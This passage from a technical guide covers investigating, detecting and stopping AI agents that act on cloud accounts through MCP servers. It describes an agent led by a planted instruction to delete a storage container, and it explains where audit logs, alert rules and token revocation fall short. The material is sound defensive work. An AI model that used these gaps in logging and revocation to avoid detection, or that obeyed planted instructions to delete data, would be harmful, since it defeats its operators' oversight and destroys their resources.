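Data Access logs for MCP are off by default, so this search will probably find neither call. An administrator turns them on by enabling the `DATA_READ` type for the service "Google Cloud MCP servers", which suggests that Google classes every tool call as a read, even one that deletes a bucket. While they are off, the Admin Activity log would show the deletion, but there would be no matching entry for the tool call.

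The company also has to turn on `DATA_READ` for Cloud Storage to record both sides of the read at 14:02. Google writes Data Access entries to the project whose data the agent accessed, so enabling them only in the project where the agent runs could miss reads in other projects. Enabling them for the whole organisation avoids this but costs more.

Each log entry identifies the account the agent used. This may be an engineer's own account or a service account, which several agents may share. Giving each agent a separate identity makes it possible to tell agents apart in the log, but the log still doesn't show which employee asked for the work.

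### Recording what happened before the call

None of the clouds' audit logs contains the user's prompt or the model's reasoning, so an investigator can't tell from them whether the engineer asked for the deletion, the model made a mistake or an attacker planted an instruction.

The logs also usually omit the text that misled the model. AWS's tool-call event is a partial exception because it includes the tool's result, so the log may contain the text if the agent read it in a file through the AWS MCP Server. The log won't contain text that came from an email or a web page, because AWS never received it.

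The AI application has to record the rest, because only it has the whole conversation. A gateway can record the tool calls that pass through it, and a prompt only if the application sends it along. For each tool call, the two together should record:

- the user, the agent, and the model's name and version
- an ID for the conversation and another for the call
- the prompt and any outside text the model had read
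- the tool, its arguments and its result
- whether a person approved the call, and what the approval prompt displayed
- the request ID that the cloud returned, if the server passes it on

The model's written reasoning can also help, if the application has access to it, but it doesn't always show what caused an action.

The investigator starts with the deletion in the cloud's log and looks for its request ID in the gateway's record, which leads to the conversation. If the server didn't pass on the request ID, the investigator has to match the identity, resource and time instead, which is less certain if an agent made hundreds of calls in those three minutes. With CloudTrail, the investigator has to sort the events first, because the files aren't in chronological order, and allow for slow calls, because each event carries the time the request finished.

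The extra records create a privacy risk because they may contain customers' names, employees' private questions or passwords that someone pasted into a chat. If AWS's tool-call log is on, it may also contain text from the confidential contract, which anyone with access to the log could read. AWS avoids this on its SageMaker server by masking arguments and results, but this prevents an investigator from seeing what the agent sent or received.

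For example, a company can keep the identities, times and IDs for a year and delete the full text after a month unless there is an incident. It should store the full text separately and give only a few investigators access. Agents should not have permission to change or delete these records. An agent that helps with an investigation should also be limited to read-only access, since the log may contain the planted instruction that misled the first agent.

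### Detecting the deletion

No published detection rule appears to be specifically for tool calls through the three providers' MCP servers. The closest is Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, which detects destructive requests made with API keys that AWS issues for calling AI models. The rule runs every five minutes and also reports attempts that AWS refused, because even a failed attempt is suspicious.

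A similar rule for MCP is easy to write on AWS. This pattern for EventBridge, a service that reacts to events, matches three dangerous operations:

```json
{
  "detail-type": ["AWS API Call via CloudTrail"],
  "detail": {
    "eventName": ["DeleteBucket", "PutBucketPolicy", "StopLogging"],
    "userIdentity": { "invokedBy": ["aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"] }
  }
}
```

The last operation, `StopLogging`, turns off logging for a trail. The rule misses requests that an agent makes through the command line, because they have no MCP mark. If the agent has its own role, a second rule can match that role and cover requests made through either MCP or the command line.

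On Azure, an administrator can set one alert on the activity log for deletions and another on the storage resource log for containers deleted through the storage API. On Google Cloud, an administrator can set an alert on the Admin Activity log for bucket deletions by an agent's service account.

An alert about the read at 14:02 would probably not have saved the container. CloudTrail often takes about five minutes to deliver an event to a trail, and the agent deleted the container three minutes after the read. Even an immediate alert would have given the person on call little time to respond. Only a rule denying the deletion, or a requirement that a person approve it, would reliably have stopped it.

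### Cutting off the agent

Revoking an agent's refresh token on AWS stops it from getting new access tokens, but AWS warns that an existing access token keeps working until it expires, which can take up to an hour. Gaonkar gives the server's default limit as three requests a second per account. At that rate, an agent could send 10,800 more requests in that hour, and a single script can make many API calls.

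For immediate containment, AWS recommends denying the sign-in session in IAM:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:SignInSessionArn": "arn:aws:signin:us-west-2:111122223333:session/EXAMPLE"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The deny usually takes effect within seconds and doesn't block the engineer's other sessions. But AWS revokes a principal's refresh tokens when a policy attached to that principal changes, so if several people share the role, attaching the deny to it may force all of them to reconnect their agents within the hour.

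The policy stops only requests from that OAuth session. An agent that connects through the proxy or runs commands on the laptop uses other credentials. If those credentials come from a role, an administrator can deny all sessions that began before a certain time, but this also interrupts colleagues who use the role. If the agent uses a permanent key, the administrator has to disable the key.

If nobody knows which agent is responsible, the company can block all requests through AWS's managed MCP servers by applying the organisation-wide policy on AWS's security blog. The deny in Gaonkar's example would never apply, because it tests whether `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is "true" and that key contains the server's name. The correct key for this test is `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`.

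The other clouds have similar delays. The times for Azure and Google Cloud in this table are typical, not guaranteed:

| Cloud | Action | Time to take effect | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Revoke the refresh token | Up to an hour | Existing access tokens until they expire |
| AWS | Deny the OAuth session | Usually seconds | Other credentials on the laptop |
| Azure | Revoke the user's sessions in Entra | Often 60 to 90 minutes | Existing access tokens, and a server with its own identity |
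| Azure | Remove the identity's role | Up to about 10 minutes | Storage keys that the agent has already read |
| Azure | Stop the company's own MCP server | Immediately | Stolen tokens and direct calls |
| Google Cloud | Deny `mcp.tools.call` | About 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more | Direct calls to the API |
| Google Cloud | Deny the storage permissions themselves | About 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more | Permissions that the policy doesn't cover |

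On Azure, stopping the MCP server is often the quickest way to cut off an agent if the company hosts the server for a team. The server holds the Azure tokens, so the agent can't use them without it, but stopping it interrupts everyone who uses it. If the server's users share its managed identity, revoking one user's sessions has little effect on the server's own access. The administrator should then also remove the identity's role, in case an intruder has copied its token.

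An agent with the Contributor role can also read a storage account's keys, which work without any Entra identity, so removing the role doesn't cancel them. The activity log shows whether anyone requested the keys, and if so, the company should replace them.

On Google Cloud, the customer can use a deny policy to block the agent's account or its OAuth client, but can't stop the managed server. The policy should also deny the storage permissions if the agent can call the API directly. Waiting for the token to expire is a poor alternative, because some tokens last up to 12 hours.

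Administrators should disable the agent's identity rather than delete it, because older log entries may contain only an ID that nobody can match to a name once the identity is gone. They also need to look for anything the agent created while it had access, because a new access key or a cloud function with its own role can keep working after every token from the original session has expired.
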